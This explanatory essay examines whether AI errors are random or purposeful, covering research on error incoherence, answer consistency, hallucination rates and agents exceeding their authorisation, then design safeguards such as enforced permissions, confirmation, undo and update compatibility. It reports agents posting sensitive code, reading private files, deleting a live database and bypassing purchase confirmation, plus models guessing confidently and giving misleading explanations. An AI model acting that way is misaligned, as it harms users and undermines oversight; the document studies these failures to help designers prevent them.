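Errors can be random in two senses. They may be scattered across questions without any pattern, or a model may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. If a model always fails on the same set of unrelated questions, its errors are random only in the first sense. Schneier and Sanders mostly meant the first sense, whereas researchers have since paid more attention to the second.

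### Two models that are wrong equally often

Suppose two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions ten times, and each gives 20 wrong answers out of 100. The steady model gets the same two questions wrong every time, while the erratic model gets each of the ten questions wrong twice.

Statisticians divide error into bias, which is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the answers differ from their own average. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and a model is right with probability *p*, the average squared error on a question is

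1 − *p* = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Averaging over the ten questions gives these results:

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Total error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share of error from variance | 0% | 80% |

A user of the erratic model can ask each question five times and take the majority answer, which cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%. This doesn't help with the steady model, because it repeats the same errors on every run. But a user who has found the two questions the steady model gets wrong can avoid them.

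A model that makes consistent errors on two subjects may have learned two wrong facts, or it may be misleading people about both subjects. A wrong goal would produce consistent errors, but so would a mechanical fault such as a stuck key.

### Whether failures resemble the pursuit of a goal

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this division in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask how very capable AI systems are likely to fail. The work came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic. They reasoned that a system pursuing a wrong goal should repeatedly produce the same unwanted result, which would appear as bias, while a "hot mess" system would take actions that serve no goal, which would appear as variance. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

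The researchers used multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the programming tasks, they scored each automatic check of the code as passed or failed, much as in the example above.

In every setting, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so question difficulty could have explained this. The researchers therefore compared repeated attempts at the same question and found that longer attempts had less consistent errors, even though they were about as accurate as shorter ones.

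The results for model size were less clear. Within one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily.

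They conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Objections to the measure

One objection is that the measure is a proportion, so it doesn't show how often a model fails or how much harm it does. If a model has the same chance *p* of passing each check, the share of error from variance is *p* under the formula above. A model that is right 99% of the time and whose errors fall at random would therefore score as 99% incoherent.

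In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM describes a model with tiny bias and somewhat larger variance, and asks why its high "incoherence" should reassure anybody. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors, replied that such a model would be in a much better position, because any bad behaviour would be less likely to be consistent across copies or over time. That is an advantage over copies that all fail together, but it doesn't help a user whose files a single erratic agent has already deleted.

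RobertM also objects that bias can come from a lack of ability. The smallest networks in the imitation task missed the target because they couldn't follow the program, not because they were aiming at something else. Any test with right answers has this problem. Sohl-Dickstein answers a related objection by saying that a deceptive model's errors would show up as bias, since the model would consistently achieve an outcome that nobody wanted. But a model can only do this if the test gives it an opportunity, and a science exam offers very few. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks probably involved no serious mistakes in what developers had trained the models to do. They worry that bias could dominate where such mistakes exist.

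The two sides also disagree about the effect of model size. RobertM says that larger models were equally or more consistent in most of the experiments, while Sohl-Dickstein says that greater intelligence went with less consistent errors in two of three settings. Those two were the imitation task and a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of AI models, humans, non-human beings and organisations. The remaining evidence, from language models themselves, is mixed.

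The result about length is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one. The effect would then come from the questions rather than from models becoming less coherent as they reason for longer. Users would still find errors on long tasks harder to reproduce. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

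In a comment on RobertM's post, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". The main models it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, are several generations old.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Newer models still give inconsistent answers, even to easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and in another it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants.

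The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and close variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Much of the fall for the best models follows from multiplying probabilities. If each answer has an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that four in a row are all right is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The lower figure is therefore not evidence of a defect beyond the 3% error rate, but it matters more to someone whose work depends on several answers in a row.

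The best models also got at least one answer right in every family, so no type of task was entirely beyond them. This fits erratic errors better than consistent ones, though a model could still fail consistently on one variant and succeed on the other three.

The errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, whereas Schneier and Sanders would have expected them to be spread evenly over topics. Extra reasoning also helped much less with visual perception than with text. A user aware of this knows roughly where to expect errors and can check answers about pictures more carefully, but still can't tell which pictures a model will misread.

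Kelly and colleagues chose the questions in a way that limits what the test can show about everyday errors. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, and the researchers kept only questions on which a failure would seem absurd. This selection raises the error rate and makes the errors look stranger than a random sample of mistakes would look.

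*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found similar inconsistency in agents. The researchers gave 15 models two sets of tasks, one in customer service and one requiring web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each model attempted each task five times. Where possible, they turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's output.

The consistency score was (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. A task that an agent always completes or always fails scores 1, one completed half the time scores 0, and one completed in four attempts out of five scores 0.36. Scores were low for all the models, including the newest, even though accuracy had risen greatly over two years. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order.

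Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, which would make their results vary more. If so, inconsistency doesn't necessarily mean that a model has stopped pursuing its goal, just as people who know several routes to work may not always take the same one.

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning also changed how often many models succeeded, although most handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding. Users can expect problems when a tool breaks, but they have little reason to expect them when they write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

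### Confidence and guessing

Schneier and Sanders's second claim, that models are as confident when wrong as when right, is now true of some models but not others. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task and found that newer models' ratings matched their overall success rates better. The ratings were less successful at separating good results from bad ones. Newer models had generally improved at this on the customer-service tasks but not on the others, where some of the newest models did worse.

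If an agent succeeds at 80 out of 100 tasks and reports 80% confidence on each one, its confidence matches its overall success rate but doesn't help the user decide which tasks to check for the 20 failures.

A model can also show its uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. This is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

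In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum effort, seems to guess far more often. It got 68% of all the questions right and scored 46 overall, on a scale from −100 to 100 where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered 22% of the questions wrongly, or about 70% of those it didn't get right.

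Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 70% of the other 40 and declines the rest, so it gives 28 wrong answers, about 32% of all the answers it gives. The second guesses wrongly on only 4% of the 40, so it gives about 2 wrong answers, or 3%. Only the second declines often enough to give users a useful warning when it can't answer correctly.

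Hallucination rates also depend on how they are measured. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the rate OpenAI published for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, was 4.2% in the first version of its launch post and 2% a few hours later. Both figures come from OpenAI's own evaluation, so they can't be compared directly with Artificial Analysis's rates.

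Overall scores on this test have improved. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54, although the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

The wide range between models suggests that undiminished confidence is avoidable. A model would learn to guess if its training rewarded right answers and gave refusals no more credit than wrong answers. Each wrong date or name could then be close to random, but the habit of guessing would be a consistent result of what the developers had rewarded.

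### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent that does something its user never authorised looks much more purposeful than one that gets a date wrong, which few people would mistake for a deliberate act. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take unauthorised actions. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases and developed them into 286 tasks for agents in a simulated environment.

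Each task specified the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and one or more actions that went beyond it. An agent exceeded its authority if it took at least one of those actions, whether or not any harm followed. In one task, the user asked for help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code and then reported the correct fix, so it completed the task but also exceeded its authority.

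The environment did not block the forbidden actions, but every task could be finished without them. Zhang and colleagues ran each task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them, and the rate for particular combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

Every task the researchers used came from a case in which an agent had overstepped, or from a variation on one, and each included some pressure to overstep. Their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one is therefore too strong for everyday use. On the other hand, their count of oversteps leaves out any unauthorised action they had not listed.

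They also compared the rates under different conditions:

| Condition | Runs that exceeded authority |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Forbidden action would do direct harm | 17.9% |
| Forbidden action would do no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Someone had planted malicious text | 17.6% |
| Ordinary pressure only | 23.5% |

The difference in how often agents took harmful and harmless actions could be due to chance, so there is no sign that they were seeking to do harm and little sign that the prospect of harm restrained them. Agents overstepped most often under ordinary pressure, when nobody was trying to mislead them, and the difference between this and planted text is much harder to attribute to chance. More reasoning made no overall difference to how often they overstepped.

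Zhang and colleagues judged the agents' actions but not the reasons for them, and some runs fit more than one explanation. A user asked one agent to find this quarter's target figure in its workspace. The agent listed the programs running on the computer, searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file, until it reached its step limit. An observer could call this snooping, but it could equally have been an aimless search by a model that often failed to stop, since the same model reached the limit in 43% of its runs with that software.

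The tendency also varies between models and tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond an authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% to 19% of runs, depending on the agent software. OpenAI designed its own test, so the 0% result may not hold for other tasks, but it suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour.

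### Where each description fits

One way to tell mechanical failures from purposeful ones is to change the circumstances. A mechanical failure should depend on the input, regardless of what it achieves, while an agent pursuing an aim should find another way to get the same result when somebody blocks the first.

Misread pictures, wrong facts and answers that change with the wording are well described as mechanical, because they appear to depend on the input and none of these results suggests that they serve an aim. The same is true of incorrect charges and refunds, the most common violation that Rabanser and colleagues found in customer service. These errors are less predictable than a stuck key. Many are intermittent, like the faults caused by a loose contact, although their concentration in visual tasks gives users some idea of when to expect them.

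Some unauthorised actions are better described as goal-directed, in the limited sense that they help finish the assigned task. The agent that posted on the forum used a forbidden method to get what its user wanted, which an agent can do without having a hidden aim of its own.

An unauthorised action can have a mechanical cause rather than a purpose. For example, an agent that deletes emails may have lost the instruction not to. Repeating the instruction helps to distinguish a lost instruction from a deliberate deletion. But even if the agent keeps deleting emails, as some did in the experiment on compaction, that doesn't show that it has an aim, because a model may give an instruction too little weight.

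Whether errors are random or purposeful is most disputed for failures on long tasks. Hägele and colleagues expect these failures to look increasingly like accidents, while their critics doubt that the measure can detect a wrong goal. An agent may also pursue a goal inconsistently, like the card cheat, whose results vary from game to game. A measure that treats variance as the absence of a goal would partly miss the cheat's purpose. A more direct test would be to run the same long task many times, block the unwanted action in half of the runs, and record how often the agent reached the same result by other means.

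## How designers can make failures easier to anticipate

Some of an AI agent's failures will stay erratic whatever its developers do, so users can't learn from experience alone when to expect them. Designers can make failures easier to foresee and reduce the harm from those that users don't foresee. Both aims came up in a 1997 debate about whether people should control their software directly or delegate work to it.

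### Steering a tool or delegating to an agent

Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, disagreed about how people should work with computers in future. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which users point at what they want to change, take small, reversible actions, and see each result within about a tenth of a second, as when they drag a file into a folder.

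Shneiderman argued that people who can predict what their actions will do feel in control and accept responsibility for the result. He thought this mattered most in emergencies. He said operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms tend to switch off an automatic system when they are unsure what it will do, even if it could have helped. He also believed that people notice things nobody would think to program an agent to look for. For example, when his laboratory plotted 4,700 juvenile justice cases on one screen, odd lines of dots turned out to be drug raids in one county.

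Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, defended software agents that learn a user's habits, take the initiative and keep working while the user does something else. She argued that people had too many tasks and too much changing information to manage everything by hand, and that most new computer users had no training. Some jobs also aren't worth doing yourself, however good the controls are. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want somebody else to repair it.

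Maes and Shneiderman partly agreed. Maes thought that agents should complement direct manipulation, that users had to understand what an agent does and what its limits are, and that they should be able to bypass it. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts out of sight as long as users can still predict what its controls will do, just as a driver can predict what the pedal will do while the engine adjusts to the temperature.

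When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes replied that she had worked on problems where errors do little harm, such as an agent recommending the wrong web page, because it would be very hard to make agents that are always right. The limited harm was a good reason to tolerate a recommendation agent's mistakes, but that reason doesn't apply to an agent that can delete files or spend money.

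*Agentic Visualization* (2025) notes that the debate still shapes how designers balance computer agency and human control. But the way people delegate has changed. One of Maes's agents sold second-hand goods, and its owner could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and finish within two months. The owner couldn't foresee who would buy the CD, but knew the lowest price the agent would accept. Someone who tells a current agent to "clean up my inbox" has set no such limits, so the agent has to infer what it may do from that sentence.

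### Limits that ordinary software enforces

Designers can restore limits like the $9 minimum. An instruction is a weak limit because the model has to retain it and give it enough weight. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from Replit, a coding company, that deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade it. A limit is stronger when ordinary software enforces it between the model and its tools. For example, a mail program that gives an agent no permission to delete will reject a delete command, whatever the model writes.

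*It's time to be right* (2026), a talk by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, recommends fixed policies of this kind. The talk lists several of the company's own products but gives no figures for how many failures they prevent. The reasoning is still sound for the actions a policy covers, because the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

The mail assistant has an expected loss of 0.32 minutes per session, of which 0.30 minutes come from the risk of wiping the inbox. If the assistant can archive messages but not delete them, only the 0.02 minutes from misfiling remain. The user must then delete unwanted messages by hand, so this limit is worthwhile if doing so takes less than 0.30 minutes, or 18 seconds, per session.

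Limiting an email assistant's permissions lets the user foresee the worst it can do to the inbox. The limit doesn't make the assistant less erratic, so the user still can't tell which message it will misfile next.

Limits also remove useful abilities, and they don't prevent harm from the actions they still allow. An agent with permission to post on a forum can post something it shouldn't. Designers have to choose between a few broad permissions, which leave room for such mistakes, and many narrow ones, which take effort to set up and may tempt users to allow everything.

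Designers can limit a system's tasks as well as its permissions. Schneier and Sanders recommend confining AI decision-making to uses that suit a system's abilities, while considering the consequences of its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its range. Finding that range is difficult because a task that is easy for people can be hard for a model, and vice versa.

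### Declining or asking first

An agent can also stop when it is unsure. Rabanser and colleagues note that engineers in aviation and nuclear power often use safe modes, which take over when uncertainty passes a set level. An AI agent could decline the task at that point or ask the user what to do.

This works only if the agent is less confident about the tasks it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 1 means every success had higher confidence than every failure, while random confidence would score about 0.5.

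Suppose an agent would fail on 10 of 100 tasks, and its designer makes it ask the user about the 20 tasks where it is least confident. If low confidence predicts failure, those 20 might include 8 of the failures. The user then answers 12 unnecessary questions, and 2 failures get through. If confidence is unrelated to failure, the 20 questions will cover only 2 failures on average. The user is interrupted just as often and may feel equally safe, but has much less protection.

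When an agent should ask the user a question also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is greater than the time a question takes divided by the time a mistake wastes. If answering a question takes 1 minute and misfiling a message wastes 2, the agent should ask only if it is more likely than not to be wrong. If wiping the inbox would waste 3,000 minutes, it should ask if there is more than a 1 in 3,000 chance that it has misunderstood. An agent's stated confidence is unlikely to be that precise, so it is safer for designers to make the agent ask before every irreversible deletion, however confident it is.

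Ordinary software, not just the agent, should enforce the requirement to ask the user before each purchase. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bypassed the confirmation step and made an unauthorised purchase. Users who expect to be asked before every purchase may watch the agent less closely.

Declining has a cost as well, because a system that refuses every hard task is predictable but useless.

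### Previews, confirmation and undo

A preview lets users inspect an agent's plan before it acts. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people delegated everyday tasks, such as booking flights, and could inspect the agent's plan and intervene. The agents helped when the plan was good and users stayed involved, but plans that merely looked plausible caused problems for trust. A preview therefore helps most when users can recognise a bad plan. For example, users who don't know what a directory junction is won't see the danger in a plan to empty a folder that contains one.

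Designers might hope that people will do the riskiest actions themselves. Dizon and colleagues tested this with 73 students, who used a website for managing posts and user accounts. One group used only its pages, another could also ask an AI assistant, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible. The 16 tasks included reading, creating, changing and deleting records.

In the study, there was no significant relationship between the type of action and how much students delegated. About half of the variation in their use of the assistant came from differences between individuals. The researchers had built the website, so a wrong deletion probably did the students little harm, and people may be more careful with their own files. Still, the result is a reason to build protection into the action instead of relying on users to be cautious.

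The assistant also reduced clicks, scrolling and page visits, but did not make people significantly faster. The recorded times included writing the request, waiting for the answer and checking the result. On tasks this short, an extra confirmation could easily make delegating slower than doing the task by hand.

An experiment with a simulated smart home gives some indirect support for asking users to confirm actions. Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, studied conflicts in which the system acts against its user, such as by turning off a light the user has just turned on. At the highest level of automation, the home acts by itself, while at a lower level it suggests actions that the user can accept or change. Among 324 online participants, conflicts reduced trust and acceptance more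 at higher levels of automation.

This may have little to do with apparent purpose. Users can easily dismiss a bad suggestion, but a bad action leaves them in the dark. The experiment also measured trust only after a short first experience. After a month, people might be less willing to answer the home's questions.

Asking for too many confirmations can make users less likely to notice the ones that matter. If an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and only one request is dangerous, the user may miss it, much as a baggage screener may miss a very rare weapon. If 990 of those actions are reversible and the agent asks only about the other 10, the user is much more likely to give the dangerous request proper attention, provided it is among the 10.

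Undo can cover the remaining 990. Its main advantage is that nobody has to predict the failure. If restoring a wiped inbox takes 5 minutes instead of 3,000, a wipe once in 10,000 sessions adds only 0.0005 minutes to the expected loss per session. Shneiderman included reversible actions in his definition of direct manipulation because he believed such interfaces reduce errors and encourage people to explore, though he presented no test of undo in the debate.

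Undo works only if users notice the error in time and the agent hasn't also destroyed the backup. It can't recall a sent message or make a published password secret again. Limiting what the agent can do or requiring confirmation is a better choice for such actions.

### Stating when a tool fails

One avoidable failure involved Shneiderman's own camera, which Alan Wexelblat was using to photograph one of the debates. During that debate, Maes suggested that autofocus cameras were a sort of agent. Almost all of Wexelblat's pictures were unusable because he didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in a small area at the centre of the frame. He had pointed it at the stage in general, so it focused on a poster in the background.

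This mechanical error was regular, but only someone who knew the rule could have predicted it. The warning "The camera focuses on whatever is in the centre, so put a person there" would have saved Wexelblat's pictures. It describes a condition that the photographer can see beforehand and includes a way to deal with it. "Autofocus may be inaccurate" would not have helped, and neither would an account of how the lens motor works.

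For an agent that compacts its conversations, a designer could write the warning "When this counter reaches 80%, repeat anything the agent must not do." This is more useful than "In long sessions, I may lose earlier instructions" because it is tied to a counter the user can see and gives them a chance to act, although repeating the instruction doesn't always work.

Such statements work best when they are few and simple. Workers in the game with Marvin learned more easily when one description covered all its failures, and users will likewise struggle to learn a list of 40 exceptions. If the list is incomplete, people may also assume that the tool is safe wherever the list doesn't mention a problem.

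### When an explanation raises trust too far

Telling people why a tool fails can make them trust it more without helping them use it. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students decided whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer.

The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the aid didn't deserve the trust.

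Explaining the mechanical cause of an error can therefore keep users from overreacting to a few mistakes by a good aid. It can also lead them to excuse the mistakes of a bad one, because the explanation makes errors less puzzling but no less frequent.

Whether users should trust an aid more depends on how well they would do without it and whether the explanation shows them when to ignore it. Suppose a person working alone is right about 80 of 100 pictures, and an aid is right about 70. The aid often mistakes shadows for soldiers, so it is right about only 15 of the 40 pictures with strong shadows, but 55 of the other 60.

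| How the person uses the aid | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows it | 70 |
| Ignores it | 80 |
| Follows it except where there are strong shadows | 87 |

The explanation that shadows confuse the aid could lead to any of these results. Someone who thinks "at least I know why it makes mistakes" and follows the aid everywhere does worse than someone who ignores it, while someone who uses the explanation to decide when to follow the aid does better than either the person or the aid could alone. If the explanation were only that "image recognition is difficult", it wouldn't help people decide when to follow this aid, and any extra reliance on it would be unwarranted.

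Designers can't tell these users apart by their trust ratings, because both might say the explanation made them trust the aid more. Designers need to check whether users rely on the aid more when it is right about a picture and less when it is wrong.

### Updates that break what users have learned

An update can make a user's knowledge of when a tool fails out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe a doctor whose AI system is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will need readmission. After a year, she has learned that she can trust its advice about elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor may still trust its advice about them and make wrong decisions that she would have avoided with the old version.

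The researchers measure how well an update preserves users' knowledge with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right.

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90 to 95 cases out of 100 but gets 4 of the old successes wrong. Both versions are right in 86 cases, so compatibility is 86/90, or about 96%.

Four of the new version's five errors are in cases where users had learned to trust the tool. Suppose a user has been checking only the 10 cases that the old version got wrong. If each check counts as a loss of 1 and each missed error as a loss of 50, the total loss before the update is 10. If the user keeps the same habit after the update, four errors get through and the total rises to 210.

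A compatibility score of 96% is also little better than chance here. The new version is 95% accurate, so if its errors fell at random, it would still get about 95% of the cases the old version handled correctly right. Developers should therefore compare a compatibility score with the new version's accuracy as well as with 100%.

Bansal and colleagues used the same kind of game with Marvin to see how such breaks affect people. Workers judged 150 objects, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had been failing on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, the update introduced new errors.

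Compatible updates improved the team's results. Incompatible updates also made Marvin more accurate, but the team did worse than it would have with no update because workers had to learn which cases Marvin now got wrong. Performance eventually stabilised again.

The payoffs help explain why a small improvement could do so much harm. As before, workers earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. A worker who knew the original boundary perfectly could earn an average of 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. After the update, the best possible average was 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents.

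If none of the new errors overlapped with the old ones, a worker who kept using the old rule would accept 65 right and 15 wrong recommendations in every 100 objects, earning an average of 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object. Each object judged by the old rule would cost the worker 3 cents, and the worker would need to judge 15 objects by the new rule to make up for that loss. With only 75 objects left, the worker would have to learn the new rule within about four objects to gain anything from the update.

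This is the worst case, since a longer game would give the better version more time to make up for what users lose while learning it. The result therefore applies most strongly to tools that change often.

Bansal and colleagues also trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to see whether ordinary retraining preserves old successes.

| Task | Compatibility, logistic regression | Compatibility, neural network |
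|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending | 72% | 53% |
| Predicting unpaid loans | 66% | 63% |
| Predicting death in hospital | 40% | 76% |

All six updated classifiers improved on the researchers' measure of performance, yet they got wrong between about a quarter and three fifths of the cases the old versions had got right. That measure reflects how well a classifier ranks cases by risk, which can improve while the share of correct decisions falls. The new hospital classifier had a compatibility of 40%, so it can have been more accurate than the old one only if the old one was right in fewer than 62.5% of cases. Some of these updates may therefore differ from the doctor's example, where the new system is more accurate. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a much bigger change than most updates to a finished product.

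The researchers propose a change to training. Normally, training reduces a loss *L*, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. They add a penalty:

*L*_c = *L* + *λD*,

where *D* is the new model's loss on only those cases that the old model got right. The larger *λ* is, the more an error on an old success counts compared with any other error. The new model remains free to correct old mistakes. A simpler alternative, training it to imitate the old model's predictions, would preserve those mistakes too.

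In tests, developers could usually gain some compatibility without losing much accuracy, but higher levels required giving up more accuracy. Perfect compatibility can also be the wrong goal. If an update would prevent a deadly error but introduce errors in a few trivial cases that the old version got right, users should get the update and a clear statement of what changed. The compatibility score counts all such new errors equally, so it can't show whether they are trivial or serious.

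### Apologies and human-like design

Agents that apologise in the first person make the cause of a failure harder to find. After reading OpenClaw's confession, for example, someone could easily overlook that the instruction was probably lost during compaction. Schneier and Sanders warn that language models can produce plausible but ridiculous explanations for their mistakes. In an everyday example from *It's time to be right*, an agent needed five attempts to draw a well-known statistical curve and kept insisting that the user was wrong about its shape.

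Shneiderman was an early critic of human-like interfaces. He thought they mislead designers, deceive users, make systems harder to predict and weaken users' sense of responsibility. Newspaper articles were already blaming computers for failures that he attributed to programmers or operators. Maes agreed that the most successful agents at the time were nearly invisible to their users and had no cute character on the screen.

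His account of the ruined photographs shows a better way to assign responsibility. He divided the blame among himself for not instructing Wexelblat, Wexelblat as the user, and the manufacturer for a design that provided too little feedback. Each share of the blame suggests a different remedy. An apology from the camera, such as "I'm sorry, I was careless", would not have taught anyone to put the subject in the centre.

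Apologies may still have some value, since people are sometimes more forgiving of human-like machines. Forgiveness is useful if it stops people from abandoning a good tool after one mistake, but harmful if it keeps them using a tool that will repeat the mistake.

Designers can separate the apology from the diagnosis by having ordinary software record what the agent did and report failures from that record. A report could read, "The agent moved 48 messages to the trash at 14:02. The 13:58 summary omitted your instruction to wait. Restore messages." This gives the user a cause that somebody can check and a remedy. When the record doesn't show the cause, the report should list it as unknown. A model's guess about why it acted as it did would be worse than no explanation, because the user might act on it.

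A false mechanical explanation would be just as misleading. People think better of a robot when its failure is attributed to a sensor than when it is attributed to a choice, so a company has a reason to call every failure a technical fault. The explanation should match the record of what happened, even when users would forgive the failure more easily if given a different one.

### Asking users to predict failures

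Designers can test whether these measures work by asking users to predict failures. Participants first use the tool or read its instructions, and then look at cases they haven't seen before. For each case, they say whether the tool will fail and, if so, how, before seeing its answer. The designers then run the tool and compare its results with the predictions.

Suppose a tool fails on 20 of 200 new cases, and a user predicts 30 failures.

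| | Tool fails | Tool succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| User predicts failure | 16 | 14 |
| User predicts success | 4 | 166 |

The user has predicted 16 of the 20 failures, a hit rate of 80%, and raised a false alarm in 14 of the 180 successes, or about 8%. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a simple score of 72 percentage points. Someone who predicts failures at random scores about zero, as does someone who always predicts failure.

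The share of correct predictions is a poor alternative. This user is right in 182 of 200 cases, or 91%, but somebody who has learned nothing and always predicts success would be right in 90%.

Whether a hit rate of 80% is good enough depends on how bad a missed error is compared with the effort of a check. If the user checks only the 30 predicted failures, four errors get through. Suppose a missed error is as bad as having to do *L* checks. The total burden, measured in checks, is then 30 + 4*L*, compared with 20*L* for checking nothing and 200 for checking everything. The predictions are worth using when *L* is between about 2 and 42. Above that, checking everything is better, even if the user has a fairly good idea of where the tool fails.

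Designers can also use the test to evaluate an explanation. One group would read the explanation and another would not, and both would predict failures in the same cases. If the first group trusts the tool more but predicts no better, the explanation has raised their trust without helping them anticipate failures. Repeating the test after an update would show how much of what users had learned about the tool's failures still applies.

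A low score doesn't show whether the user or the tool is at fault. If a tool fails at random on one tenth of every kind of case, even a perfectly informed user will score about zero. Running the tool several times on each case helps separate the two explanations, because it shows which failures recur and can therefore be learned.

The test also needs plenty of failures. With only 20, a hit rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. Designers can add known failures, but participants may then become more suspicious than they would be in everyday use. Collecting more ordinary cases would be better, though a tool that seldom fails would require a great many of them.

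### Reporting severity beside the average

A high score on this test can still leave users exposed if the four failures they miss are the worst ones. Designers therefore need to report how harmful failures are as well as how often they happen. *It's time to be right* calls for benchmarks that record severity as well as pass or fail, and argues that defects, more than a lack of ability, will limit how widely people can use agents. Frequent trivial defects are acceptable for many jobs, but if defects are rare and serious, agents will mainly benefit experts who can find and repair them.

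Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could look good on average. They calculate safety separately, as

1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation),

with a severity of 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one.

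Even this score can hide how serious an agent's violations are. If one agent commits minor violations in 8% of tasks and another commits serious ones in 2%, both score 0.98, since 0.08 × 0.25 and 0.02 × 1 are both 0.02. The scale also makes a serious violation only four times as bad as a minor one, whereas the wiped inbox in the earlier example was 1,500 times as bad as a misfiled message. Users would learn more from seeing the rate and severity separately, along with the worst failure anybody has observed.

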